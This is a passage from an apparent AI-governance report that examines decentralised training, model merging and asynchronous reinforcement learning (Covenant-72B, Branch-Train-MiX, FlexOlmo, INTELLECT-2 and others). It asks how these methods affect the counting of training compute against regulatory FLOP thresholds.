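The experiments by Charles and colleagues used sites under one company's control. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that anyone with suitable hardware could join. Covenant AI, a developer of decentralised training, carried it out with Mila, a Canadian research institute. The model has 72.7 billion parameters and trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which comes to 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP by the 6ND formula.

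Each participant, or peer, needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. A peer trained its copy for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes, then uploaded its changes to online storage for the others to download. The method, SparseLoCo, is related to DiLoCo and compresses these changes heavily. It divides the weights into blocks of 4,096 and sends only the 64 largest changes in each, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. A block then takes 896 bits instead of 131,072 at full 32-bit precision, about 146 times fewer. The peer adds most of the remaining changes to the next round's, so they still reach the model later. This probably explains why 2 bits were enough here, while Douillard, Rush and colleagues found that sending every change with 2 bits raised the loss by 32%.

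The peers compressed each exchange 146-fold and exchanged only once every 30 steps, which together cut the data sent by a factor of about 4,400 compared with sending full 32-bit gradients at every step. Each exchange took about 70 seconds, so the peers spent about 94.5% of the time computing. The figure was about 82% for INTELLECT-1, an earlier internet run of a model with 10 billion parameters.

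The connections may have been faster than the paper suggests. Lidin and colleagues assume that each peer could download at most 500 megabits per second. A compressed update is about 2 gigabytes by the figures above, so downloading 19 of them at that speed would take ten minutes. Either the links were faster or the stated unit is wrong. Even 500 megabytes per second, eight times the stated speed, would be far slower than data-parallel training requires.

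Because anyone could join, a peer might submit faulty or copied work. A validator therefore tested whether each peer's changes lowered the loss on small samples of data, and chose up to 20 contributions for each round. Peers earned rewards through a blockchain, a shared public ledger. At least 70 peers took part over the whole run, and an average of 16.9 contributed to each round. About 6,190 rounds of 21 minutes each add up to roughly three months.

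The benchmark results are close to those of some older models trained in single data centres. In the table below, ARC-Challenge tests school science, HellaSwag tests whether a model can complete everyday descriptions, and MMLU consists of exam questions from many subjects. The compute figures are calculated using 6ND, and the averages cover all seven tests that Lidin and colleagues report.

| Model | Training | FLOP | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | MMLU | Average |
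|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | Internet, open to anyone | 4.8 × 10^23 | 56.8 | 80.6 | 67.1 | 69.6 |
| LLM360 K2 (65B) | Centralised | 5.5 × 10^23 | 53.8 | 82.9 | 65.5 | 69.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | Centralised | 8.4 × 10^23 | 57.4 | 84.3 | 65.6 | 71.3 |
| Consilience (40B) | Internet, approved peers | 2.9 × 10^23 | 31.1 | 63.7 | 24.2 | 49.0 |
| INTELLECT-1 (10B) | Internet, approved peers | 0.6 × 10^23 | 44.8 | 70.3 | 32.7 | 57.7 |

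These scores can't be used to calculate a split efficiency, because the models used different data and nobody trained Covenant-72B at a single site for comparison. Its MMLU score rose from 62.5 to 67.1 in a short final phase on selected data, including instructions and mathematics, so a lot of its lead on that test comes from the choice of data. Training data has also improved since Llama 2 was released in 2023. The results do rule out a very large loss of quality from slow links alone, at least at this size.

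Covenant-72B is still small compared with the largest centralised runs. Llama 3.1 405B used almost 80 times as much compute, and the two models that Kumar and Manning counted above 10^26 FLOP by April 2025 each used more than 200 times as much. The whole Covenant-72B run would have been below even the 10^24 FLOP limit in MIRI's draft treaty. A peer that contributed to every round performed about 3 × 10^22 FLOP.

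Epoch AI estimates that decentralised training is growing about 20-fold a year and considers it technically feasible at frontier scale, but doubts that these projects will match the compute of the leading developers this decade. A fixed legal limit is easier to reach because the frontier keeps moving. At 20-fold a year, a successor to Covenant-72B would pass 10^25 FLOP about a year later. But training compute grew only eightfold in the 15 months or so between INTELLECT-1, which appeared in late 2024, and Covenant-72B. At that rate, it would take closer to two years.

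### Frontier developers' own multi-site training

Large companies already train across sites, mainly because a single location may not have enough electricity. Kryś, Sharma and Egan list OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as models trained in more than one data centre. Google also trained its first Gemini model this way, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* says that some of Google DeepMind's runs covered several campuses. The companies have not disclosed how far apart the sites were.

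These developers don't necessarily need DiLoCo, since they can pay for faster links. Transformer quotes Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, as saying that Microsoft alone had signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fibre companies to connect its data centres. Kryś, Sharma and Egan also cite an analysis suggesting that companies could use existing fibre-optic cables that carry no traffic. With enough bandwidth, several sites can run ordinary data-parallel training without losing quality, so the split efficiency is 1 apart from any time spent waiting.

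Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (October 2025) describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run spread over about a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Epoch AI expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts before they adopt such a network. At the time of the report, xAI planned to expand its 350-megawatt data centre in Memphis to 1.5 gigawatts.

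A developer with a network of that size would not benefit from a limit applied to each site separately, because each site would be too large. Each would have about 0.8 gigawatts, enough to power about 550,000 H100s, assuming 1.5 kilowatts per H100 including cooling and networking. At 40% utilisation, one site would pass 10^25 FLOP in about half a day. A per-site limit favours a developer with several medium-sized data centres. For example, a developer with two data centres of 5,000 H100s each could train the example model in 58 days without either one passing the limit.

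### One owner or many contributors

Kryś, Sharma and Egan propose separate names for two arrangements that people often confuse. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates a run across distant clusters, while in decentralised training many contributors supply the chips and no central organisation coordinates them. Both can use the same algorithms, but a regulator who wants to add up the compute used across sites faces different obstacles in each case.

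The obstacle to counting a distributed run's compute is mostly the wording of the rule. The sites produce one shared set of weights, so a rule that counts all training of a model automatically includes every site. The coordinating company knows which sites took part and how many tokens each processed. In Decoupled DiLoCo, the syncer logs each site's token counts and failures. Multiplying each site's tokens by 6N and adding the results gives the whole run's compute, however often sites joined or left. A rule that counts each site separately does not add these figures together. If the sites are in several countries, the rule must also specify which authority receives the total.

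Decentralised training makes it less clear who has to add up the compute. Under a per-site rule, each of Covenant-72B's peers would have a tiny total and no reason to report anything, and their eight-chip machines may also be too small for a rule that registers clusters by size. Covenant-72B's total is still easy to calculate because the team published the number of parameters and tokens. An open project has to tell its participants what they are training, but a company can keep the same facts secret.

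Covenant-72B was also more centrally directed than the word "decentralised" implies. The validator selected which contributions to use. The team chose the model and the data, extended the learning-rate schedule when fewer peers took part than expected, and lowered the outer learning rate when progress slowed. A law could therefore treat the organisation that designs and steers such a run as its developer. Kryś, Sharma and Egan noted in 2025 that no training protocol was yet fully decentralised, though some projects aimed to be.

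If a run without a central server succeeded, peers would check each other's work and combine their updates themselves. An authority might know that the run had passed the threshold but have nobody to hold responsible for it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls this the "no off-switch problem" and warns that large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade if the methods keep scaling. It cites a stronger objection by Mueller, who argues that AI compute is simply distributed computing and that governing it would require unrealistic control over computers in general. Kryś, Sharma and Egan are less pessimistic, because training over slow links still needs as many chips as before. They expect companies with the largest data centres to remain ahead and consider export controls on chips still relevant.

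## Merging separately trained models: Branch-Train-MiX, Command A and FlexOlmo

In model merging, the models train separately, and the developer combines their weights once, at the end. This removes almost all of the communication that a DiLoCo run needs, but also the regular corrections that keep its copies alike, so the result depends heavily on how far the models have diverged.

### Averaging weights and adding task vectors

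The simplest way to merge models is to average each weight across them. The models need the same architecture and usually must have started from the same checkpoint. A neural network can store a feature in many different places, because swapping two of its internal units along with their connections leaves its output unchanged. Two models trained from different random weights will generally store their features in different places, so averaging them mixes unrelated features. Models that branch from one checkpoint start with their features in the same places, and averaging tends to work while they stay close to that arrangement.

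Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, describe merging in terms of task vectors. A task vector is the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights θ_i and the base model's weights θ_0. In its basic form, a merge of k models is:

v_i = θ_i − θ_0

θ_merged = θ_0 + α_1 v_1 + … + α_k v_k

If every α is 1/k, this is the plain average. A single round of DiLoCo that lasted for the whole of training would produce the same result if the outer optimizer had no momentum.

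Interference arises when the task vectors conflict. Suppose a weight starts at 1.00, training on code raises it to 1.10 and training on mathematics lowers it to 0.94. The average is 1.02, which keeps only a fifth of the code model's increase and raises the weight even though the maths model had lowered it. Even without a conflict, averaging k models shrinks a change that only one of them made to 1/k of its size. Two common methods, TIES and DARE, are meant to reduce the damage by removing some of the changes before combining the rest. The choice of method matters less as the number of models grows. With eight experts and a 32-billion-parameter base, the four methods that Wang and colleagues tested produced losses within about 2% of each other.

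Longer separate training can ruin an averaged model. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) averaged 7-billion-parameter models that specialised in mathematics, code, tool use and safety. When the specialists had only been through post-training, the averaged model scored 36.9 across seven test categories, up from 31.3 for the starting model. When some of them had also been pretrained further on text from their own field, the averaged model scored 6.5 and barely functioned. The researchers suspect that the extra pretraining moved the models too far apart.

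### Command A: averaging in a production model

*Command A* (2025) describes how Cohere, a Canadian company, built a commercial model with 111 billion parameters by averaging separately trained copies. Cohere pretrained one model in the ordinary way and taught it to follow instructions. It then fine-tuned six copies separately, for code, safety, mathematics, multilingual use, long texts and answering questions from retrieved documents. After averaging them, it made six copies of the result, trained each with reinforcement learning and averaged again. Finally, it trained the merged model as a whole in a "polishing" stage.

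The merged model scored 1.8% lower on average than the best expert in each field, with the largest drop in code. A few further training steps at a low learning rate brought many scores back to the experts' level or higher. Cohere chose the weight of each expert by manual search and found no significant benefit from more complicated methods. Keeping the experts consistent mattered more than making each one as strong as possible. Small differences in style or formatting between experts could cause what Cohere calls "collisions", in which one expert damages another's skills, so Cohere also trained every expert on some data from other fields.

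Command A is good evidence that merging works at commercial scale, but all six experts started from the same pretrained model. Splitting only the later training doesn't bring a large pretraining run below a compute limit. The 1.8% figure also compares the merged model with its own experts, not with one model trained on all the data, so it can't be used to calculate a split efficiency.

### Branch-Train-MiX: keeping the experts apart inside one model

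A merge can avoid averaging the parts that differ most by keeping several versions of them. This uses a mixture-of-experts architecture, in which some layers contain several parallel blocks, called experts, and a small component called a router selects which of them process each token. Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024), in *Branch-Train-MiX*, built such a model at Meta from separately trained copies of Llama 2 7B:

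1. They made three copies of the model.
2. They trained the copies apart, on 201 billion tokens of mathematical data, 210 billion of code and 42 billion of Wikipedia.
3. They placed the copies' feedforward layers, which process each token on its own, side by side as experts. The original Llama 2 supplied a fourth expert. They averaged everything else, including attention.
4. They added a router and trained the combined model on 80 billion tokens from all the sources.

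For a token with internal representation x, each combined layer computes:

FF(x) = g_1(x) FF_1(x) + … + g_4(x) FF_4(x)

The router sets the factors g, and all but two are zero, so the model runs only two experts per token. The last step took 23% of the compute spent after branching. It is needed because the router starts untrained and the averaged attention layers have never been used with these experts.

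The merged model averaged 47.9 across maths, code, knowledge, reasoning and MMLU, up from 40.7 for Llama 2 7B. An ordinary model that continued training on the same data reached 44.5, but it used only 6.7 billion parameters per token, compared with 11.1 billion for the merged model. A fairer comparison is sparse upcycling, which copies the feedforward layers before any further training and then trains the whole mixture jointly. It scored 47.3 with roughly equal GPU time.

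But Branch-Train-MiX used more FLOP than the joint model in the same GPU time. Its separate copies needed less compute per token and used the hardware more efficiently, so it processed 533 billion tokens while the joint model processed 252 billion. By the 6ND formula, training after branching took about 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP for the merged model and 1.7 × 10^22 for the joint one. The split efficiency of this stage was therefore about 0.7, or slightly more because the merged model scored a little higher. Including Llama 2's pretraining of about 8 × 10^22 FLOP on both sides raises it to about 0.94.

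These figures are rough because the mix of data also affected the scores. Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained another joint model on the same data as Branch-Train-MiX, and it scored only 46.3 despite using about twice as much compute as the joint model above. It was trained on the specialised data first and the broader mix later, while the better model was trained on the broader mix throughout.

### FlexOlmo and BAR: experts without joint training

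Branch-Train-MiX still needs one party to hold all the data for the last step. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025), a project led by the Allen Institute for AI, removed this requirement so that organizations such as hospitals or publishers could contribute to a model without handing over their data.

FlexOlmo starts with a public model with 7 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens. Each data owner then builds a small mixture of two experts, both copied from the public model. The owner freezes one expert and the attention layers, and trains only the other expert and its part of the router. Because every new expert is trained alongside the same frozen one, it is easier to combine with experts it was not trained with. The router scores each expert for every token by comparing the token with a list of numbers that summarises the expert's data. Developers can add or remove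 an expert by adding or removing its feedforward layers and its list.

Shi and colleagues simulated the data owners by training seven experts on separate datasets, including news, academic papers and Reddit posts, for about 50 billion tokens each. The combined model averaged 52.4 across ten test categories, compared with 42.4 for the public model. Without training after the merge, the combined model still reached 51.3.

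A smaller version of FlexOlmo with four experts, including the public one, scored 47.8. A mixture trained jointly with the same compute, which was enough for only half the data, scored 46.3, and one trained with twice the compute on all the data scored 51.5. Interpolating between these two gives FlexOlmo a split efficiency of about 1.2 for the stage after the public model. The test used only 100 questions per subtask, so the exact value is uncertain, but there is no sign of a large loss from splitting. Training each expert with the fixed partner was essential, since a version without this paired training scored 38.8. Plain averaging of specialists trained on the same datasets scored 39.6, below the 42.5 that the maths specialist scored alone.

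BAR (Branch-Adapt-Route), which Morrison and colleagues introduced in 2026, extends the approach to models that have already been post-trained. Freezing the shared layers no longer worked, as an expert in tool use scored 20.3 on that subject with them frozen and 46.4 with the input and output layers unfrozen. BAR therefore unfreezes more of the shared layers as training proceeds and averages them afterwards. It then trains only the router, on 5% of the fine-tuning data. The final five-expert model averaged 49.1. Repeating the later stages of training on all the data at once produced a model that scored 50.5, though the two runs were not matched for compute.

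### Broader skills or a more capable model

Does merging k models that each used compute C match one model trained with kC? An average over many subjects can hide the answer, because gaining one new skill from each expert raises a model's average without making it better at anything the experts had in common. The table therefore separates the subjects that had their own expert from more general tests. BBH is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The joint runs shown use equal GPU time for Branch-Train-MiX, equal FLOP for the four-expert FlexOlmo and equal domain data for BAR.

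| Merged model | Test | Before branching | Merged | Joint run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch-Train-MiX | Maths | 8.6 | 27.4 | 28.2 |
| Branch-Train-MiX | Code | 16.8 | 34.0 | 30.7 |
| Branch-Train-MiX | MMLU | 46.1 | 52.5 | 52.1 |
| Branch-Train-MiX | Reasoning | 63.3 | 63.5 | 62.9 |
| FlexOlmo | Maths | 8.1 | 50.7 | 49.4 |
| FlexOlmo | Code | 1.0 | 17.3 | 22.2 |
| FlexOlmo | MMLU | 57.0 | 59.9 | 57.8 |
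| FlexOlmo | BBH | 35.6 | 47.1 | 48.6 |
| BAR | Maths | 23.6 | 56.2 | 55.9 |
| BAR | Code | 11.8 | 49.9 | 59.6 |
| BAR | Knowledge | 28.5 | 28.4 | 27.0 |
| BAR | Reasoning | 29.8 | 30.8 | 31.8 |

Most of the improvement is in mathematics and code. They account for about two-thirds of FlexOlmo's average gain, though they are only two of its eight categories. BAR hardly improved in knowledge or reasoning, and its conversation score fell from 48.9 to 38.7. The joint runs on the same specialised data show a similar pattern, so merging is not the only cause.

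Where a general score did rise, one expert had usually achieved most of the gain alone. The maths expert in Branch-Train-MiX scored 52.0 on MMLU, half a point below the merged model, and FlexOlmo's maths expert scored 45.4 on BBH. FlexOlmo's MMLU result is a partial exception, because the merged model beat the best single expert by 2.2 points.

Merging comes close to joint training, and sometimes beats it, for adding specialised skills to an existing model. None of these experiments tests the case that matters most for a threshold, in which a developer does most of the pretraining separately and wants a model that is better at everything. In Branch-Train-MiX, the separate training was only about 18% of a total that includes Llama 2's pretraining compute. Erben and colleagues expect capabilities to grow more slowly than the combined compute. That remains plausible for general ability, but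 these results do not support it for a set of distinct skills.

Training the experts on more similar data might help. *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* (2026) reports that giving a code specialist more weight in a merge with a maths specialist cut the score on MATH-500, a mathematics test, from about 85 to below 50. No setting kept both skills at the specialists' level. Models each trained on a mixture of the two subjects kept strong scores in both across a wide range of settings. But merging adds less when the models have learned much the same things.

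### How merging scales

Wang and colleagues measured what happens as the number of experts grows. They merged Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters in 10,866 combinations of up to nine experts, covering five areas of mathematics, three sciences and code. For a base model with N parameters, the average loss after merging k experts followed:

L(N, k) = L_∞(N) + A(N) / (k + b)

L_∞ is the floor that the loss approaches as the number of experts grows, A sets the size of the remaining gap, and b is a small correction. Each task vector combines a direction common to all experts with its own deviation. Averaging k of them leaves the common part intact and divides the variance of the deviations by k, which produces the 1/k pattern.

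Six experts were enough for 90% of the improvement that nine achieved. The floor is the main problem for a divided training effort. Each new expert adds another C to the compute, but the merged model's loss can't fall below the floor, so beyond some point the split efficiency falls in proportion to 1/k. A single run isn't limited by this floor, because its loss keeps falling as its compute grows. The formula describes narrow experts with a fixed amount of fine-tuning, so the floor for models with long separate pretraining could be higher or lower. The formula also doesn't cover merges that keep the experts separate behind a trained router.

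Larger models seem to merge more easily. With nine experts, the loss fell from 0.739 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.430 at 32 billion. Larger models have a lower loss anyway, but the gap that more experts could close also stayed level or shrank. Cohere's results at 111 billion parameters are consistent with this, since large changes to the experts' weights moved the scores in a field by only 2% to 3%.

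### The shared starting model limits the division

All of these methods begin from a common checkpoint, which restricts how evenly a developer can divide the compute. If the shared model took S and each of k branches adds B, then:

compute behind one branch = S + B

compute behind the merged model = S + kB

Suppose a rule counts each branch with its ancestors but does not add the branches together. If S is 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP and B is just under 0.2 × 10^25, every branch stays below 10^25, and a merged model needs slightly more than six branches to reach the example's 2 × 10^25. It would need about twelve at the ratio in Branch-Train-MiX, where the maths and code branches each added only about 10% to the compute of Llama 2. Two branches could reach the same total only if they shared almost no earlier training, and averaging usually fails in that case. DiLoCo, by contrast, can divide a run almost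 evenly from the start.

### What a regulator could still use

Merging leaves less to observe than other ways of dividing the work. Two branches of the example model would each have to send 400 gigabytes of weights once, whereas DiLoCo with an exchange every 100 steps would send about 10,000 times as much. Averaging the branches takes about 4 × 10^11 operations, and training them takes about 50 trillion times as many. An observer couldn't tell from the network traffic or the size of the final computation that a large model had been created.

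Merged models may not have been trained under a common plan. Wang and colleagues also merged models that other people had published on Hugging Face. In such a case, the models' combined training compute could pass a threshold when they are merged, even though no single developer had trained above it and the original developers knew nothing about the merge.

Merged models need a common starting point, which is probably the most useful clue. Every FlexOlmo expert comes with an identical frozen copy of the public model's attention layers, so comparing the weights would immediately show the connection. Averaged models should also resemble their ancestor, though probably less closely after longer training. Shared ancestry alone proves little, because tens of thousands of otherwise unrelated models descend from Llama. It also does not show how much compute each branch used.

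A final stage of joint training is easier to notice when it is large. In an effort of the example's size, it would take almost 5 × 10^24 FLOP at the 23% share in Branch-Train-MiX. The later methods have made this stage very small, or unnecessary in FlexOlmo's case, so a rule that depended on it would miss them. Testing may leave more of a record. Cohere found that merging took few resources but evaluating each candidate took many, and it used about 500 measures to guide the final model. Ordinary development also involves a lot of testing, so this evidence would mainly help to confirm a suspicion.

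A regulator could instead require developers to declare every model in a merge, the models' common ancestor and the compute used for each branch. The total should count the common ancestor once. For Branch-Train-MiX, this gives about 1.0 × 10^23 FLOP. Adding up the full history of each of the four experts would count Llama 2's pretraining four times and give 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

Declarations are harder to collect when the experts come from different organisations. Each data owner in a project like FlexOlmo knows only its own compute, so the organisation that assembles the model would need each owner's compute figure along with its weights. Users can also attach or remove experts after release, so the rule would have to specify whether the total covers every available expert or only those in a particular copy of the model.

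## Reinforcement learning with rollouts generated elsewhere: AlphaGo Zero and INTELLECT-2

When a developer merges models, every site has to train a model, but in reinforcement learning, the machines that generate rollouts do not update the model's weights, though they may do most of the computing.

### The rollout loop

One step of reinforcement learning for a language model usually goes like this:

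1. Inference machines take a batch of tasks, such as maths problems, and generate several rollouts for each with the current weights.
2. A scorer grades every rollout. The scorer can be a program that checks the answer or runs tests on code, or it can be another model.
3. The training cluster updates the weights so that the better rollouts become more likely and the worse ones less likely.
4. The cluster sends the new weights to the inference machines, which start on the next batch.

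A common method called GRPO judges each rollout against the others for the same task. In its simplest form, the advantage of rollout i in a group of G is its reward minus the group's average:

A_i = r_i − (r_1 + … + r_G) / G

If 4 of 16 attempts are correct and earn a reward of 1, the average reward is 0.25. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns almost nothing from them, although generating them took as much compute.

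How developers divide their machines between the two jobs varies. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a small group of training machines, a larger group for inference and a separate cluster for scoring. *T1* (2026), a paper on training a model to work in a computer terminal, used about half of its chips for inference. It gives the time per step, with n of G chips generating rollouts, as:

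T = max(R/n, C/(G − n))

R is the chip time that rollouts need, and C is the chip time that training needs. Each step takes as long as the slower job, so the best division of chips has both jobs finish together. In an earlier configuration, generating rollouts with three copies of the model instead of one cut the step from about 60 minutes to 23 without extra hardware.

### Why slightly outdated weights are good enough

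If the two groups took turns, each would sit idle while the other worked. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, both run all the time, so the training cluster learns from rollouts that an earlier version of the model produced. This works because a slightly older model's attempt still has a valid score, and a single training step changes the model very little.

The training cluster can also correct for the difference by weighting each token by a ratio:

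ρ = probability of the token under the current weights ÷ its probability under the weights that generated it

A token whose probability has risen from 0.20 to 0.22 gets a weight of 1.1. Developers usually limit how much a very large or small weight can affect the update. *Motif 3* (2026), a report on a language model, describes using this correction and discarding any rollout more than one update old.

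Other developers accept longer delays. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter model with rollouts up to four steps out of date, and the model's rewards rose as fast as with no delay. That test used texts of at most 2,048 tokens, so it's weaker evidence about tasks that take hours. For its long coding tasks, Cursor let the inference machines switch to newer weights mid-rollout, so the later tokens came from a more recent model.

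Because this kind of training tolerates delay, the sites need only a loose connection. In DiLoCo, every site changes the weights, and the sites have to reconcile their changes. In this setup, one central trainer sends new weights to scattered inference machines, which *AuroraRL* (2026) identifies as the critical traffic. Those machines return text and never need to contact each other, because no rollout depends on another.

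The new weights also compress well. Inference machines typically store each weight in 16 bits, which leaves only two or three significant digits. In the common 16-bit format, the next value after 0.01 is about 6 × 10^-5 away. One update moves a weight by roughly the learning rate, which was 3 × 10^-7 for INTELLECT-2, so a weight of 0.01 would need around 200 updates in the same direction to reach the next value. Most 16-bit weights therefore stay the same from one step to the next, and the trainer can send only those that changed.

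*Frontier RL Is Cheaper Than You Think*, an article by the model-hosting company Fireworks AI, reports that more than 98% of weights were identical between consecutive checkpoints. The average update was 20.3 GiB, compared with 1,024 GiB for the full model. Fireworks AI has a commercial interest in this result, but an independent paper, *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), also reports updates about 79 times smaller than the full weights, with no loss of information.

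Sending 2% of the weights of the example 200-billion-parameter model transfers 8 gigabytes per step. If a step lasts 20 minutes, a connection of about 53 megabits per second is enough. Ordinary data-parallel training of the same model between two sites needed 640 gigabits per second, about 12,000 times as much.

### AlphaGo Zero: when generating data dominates

AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind published in 2017, learned entirely by playing against itself. Its neural network suggested moves, and a search procedure explored how the game might continue and picked a better move. Training adjusted the network to predict the search's choices. The stronger network improved the next round of searches, and the cycle repeated.

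In their report for the Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo Zero used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to generate each move and 10^11 FLOP to train on it, a ratio of 540 to 1. Since training on an example takes about as much compute as three forward passes, the search must have run the network about 1,600 times per move.

The weight updates were therefore only about 0.2% of the total. At that ratio, a developer who counted only the updates could report 2 × 10^22 FLOP for an effort that used more than 10^25. The gap is far smaller for a language model, which ordinarily makes one forward pass for each token it generates.

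### INTELLECT-2: rollouts from volunteers

INTELLECT-2 is a 32-billion-parameter model from Prime Intellect, which had earlier trained INTELLECT-1 over the internet. The company started from QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba that had already undergone extensive reinforcement learning, and trained it further on 285,000 tasks. Of these, 259,000 were maths problems and the rest were Python coding challenges. Each answer received a reward of 1 if correct and 0 if incorrect, with a small penalty for missing a requested length.

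Prime Intellect updated the weights on a trusted cluster, but anyone with suitable hardware could generate rollouts. Inference needs much less memory than training, so contributors could use consumer graphics cards as well as data-centre chips. The paper thanks 18 contributors, most by online nicknames.

In each step, the contributors generated 16 answers to each of 256 tasks, and the training cluster made eight weight updates from the resulting 4,096 rollouts. Sending out the 62 gigabytes of new weights took 14 minutes on average, without the compression that later systems used. In the main run, it took another 29 minutes to get enough checked rollouts for a batch, and 21 minutes to train on a batch. The team trained on rollouts from weights at least two steps old, so most of these delays overlapped with training and the training chips were rarely idle.

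Contributors earned rewards for their work, so the team needed to detect cheating. A contributor might run a smaller model to save money, stop answers early or submit only easy tasks. Validators made several checks:

- The contributor's machine stored a compact fingerprint of the model's internal values every 32 tokens. A validator ran the finished text through the correct model and compared the fingerprints. It could process all the tokens at once instead of one after another, which made checking up to 100 times faster than generating.
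- The validator looked at how probable the chosen tokens were under the correct model. Text from a smaller model contains too many improbable ones.
- An answer had to reach the maximum length or stop at a point where the model gave stopping a probability above 0.1.
- A formula based on the contributor's address and the step number selected the tasks, so contributors could not pick their own.

Contributors who failed these checks lost money and were removed from the run. Validators tested random samples, usually within a minute. Making the fingerprints slowed generation by only about 1%.

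Jaghouar and colleagues report that inference took about 4.5 times as much compute as training. At 2N FLOP per generated token and 6N per trained token, that works out to 13 or 14 generated tokens for each trained one. One reason is that the team discarded every group whose answers all earned the same reward and kept generating until the remaining groups filled a batch. The team expects inference to take a larger share as models practise on harder tasks with fewer successes.

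The final model was only slightly better than the one they started with:

| Test | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 64.8 | 64.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 66.1 | 67.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 66.3 | 66.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.4 | 81.5 |

AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so the gain there amounts to less than one question. Jaghouar and colleagues attribute the small gain to the starting model, which had little left to gain from this kind of training. The model was also less stable to train than a similar one without earlier reinforcement learning, and they suspect that each further round makes training harder. If so, a developer can usefully add only a limited number of separate reinforcement learning stages. The run shows that strangers in different places can supply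 most of the compute for reinforcement learning. We can't calculate a split efficiency from it, because nobody trained QwQ-32B on the same tasks at a single site.

### Composer 2: rollouts in several regions

Cursor used a similar arrangement commercially, and at a much larger scale, to train Composer 2, its coding model built on Kimi K2.5. The training job used AI chips in three regions and ordinary processors in four. Fireworks AI generated the rollouts on clusters in the United States and Europe. The model practiced in virtual machines, each containing a full programming environment, and a single cluster could manage hundreds of thousands of them.

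After every training step, Cursor uploaded the changes to the weights to shared cloud storage. Each inference cluster downloaded them and reconstructed the model without a direct connection to the training cluster. The model has about a trillion parameters, but Cursor says the changes came to "a handful of gigabytes". According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Composer 2.5 followed the same training recipe.

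Fireworks AI was therefore the third company, after Moonshot AI and Cursor, to contribute compute to the model.

### Working out the total

Suppose a developer starts with a model of 200 billion active parameters that has used 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP in pretraining, about a third as much as the main example. The developer generates 10 trillion tokens of rollouts, keeps 2.5 trillion and trains on those:

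generating: 2 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 4 × 10^24 FLOP

training: 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2.5 × 10^12) = 3 × 10^24 FLOP

Whether the model passes 10^25 FLOP depends on which of these go into the sum. Each row below adds one item to the row above.

| What the rule counts | Total FLOP | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and training on the retained rollouts | 0.95 × 10^25 | No |
| Generating the retained rollouts | 1.05 × 10^25 | Yes |
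| Generating the discarded rollouts | 1.35 × 10^25 | Yes |
| A scoring model of equal size that reads every rollout | 1.75 × 10^25 | Yes |

If the model generates r tokens for every token the developer trains on, generation takes r/3 times as much compute as training. The two are equal at r = 3, and r is 4 in this example. At INTELLECT-2's ratio of 4.5, the same amount of training would need 1.35 × 10^25 FLOP of rollouts, for a total of 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP without a scoring model.

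These figures are slightly low because the model also has to process the task and any tool output, at about 2N FLOP per token. Attention adds more compute when rollouts are long.

### Should rollouts count?

Erben and colleagues would count both the weight updates and the computation that creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. AlphaGo Zero's games count because they reflected what the network could do at that moment and would have been much less useful for training a different one. Rollouts count for the same reason. Leaving them out would also give developers a reason to move compute from weight updates to generation.

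The argument is weaker for language models, because their rollouts can be useful to others. A version of Alibaba's Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs scored 69.9 on AIME 2024 in Jaghouar and colleagues' tests, compared with 78.6 for DeepSeek-R1. Erben and colleagues recommend excluding generated text that any developer could reuse, much as nobody counts the effort of writing human text. However, they note that the EU AI Act mentions synthetic data among the activities to count.

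Asynchronous training makes it difficult to separate the two kinds of data by age. A rollout from the previous step clearly depends on the model in training and a text written by last year's model does not, but there is no obvious cut-off between them. A workable rule would be to count everything that any checkpoint from a training run generates for that run.

The case for excluding discarded rollouts is weaker than the case for excluding abandoned experiments, which Erben and colleagues leave out because their results never enter the final weights. One could say the same of a rollout that nobody trained on, but generating it can still improve the training data. When a developer discards a group of rollouts because every answer was right, the developer had to generate that group to find out that the task was too easy.

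Developers discard some rollouts for reasons unrelated to selection. *T1* starts more attempts than it needs and cancels the slowest, and *Motif 3* throws away rollouts that arrive too late. A rule could exempt such waste, but an inspector would then have to check why the developer discarded each rollout. Counting every generated token is simpler and needs only one total. But a wasteful developer could then cross the threshold with a weaker model than an efficient developer would.

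Comparing a maths answer with the solution takes negligible compute, but a large scoring model that reads every rollout could use as much as generating them. Erben and colleagues would count a scoring model's inference, and would count its training only if it learns together with the main model. They would also let developers skip detailed tracking of items that together make up less than 20% of the total. In the example, generation is 30% of the 1.35 × 10^25 FLOP total, so developers would have to track it in detail. Preference tuning of Tülu 405B, an open model that learned from scored pairs of answers, took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, which is negligible at this scale.

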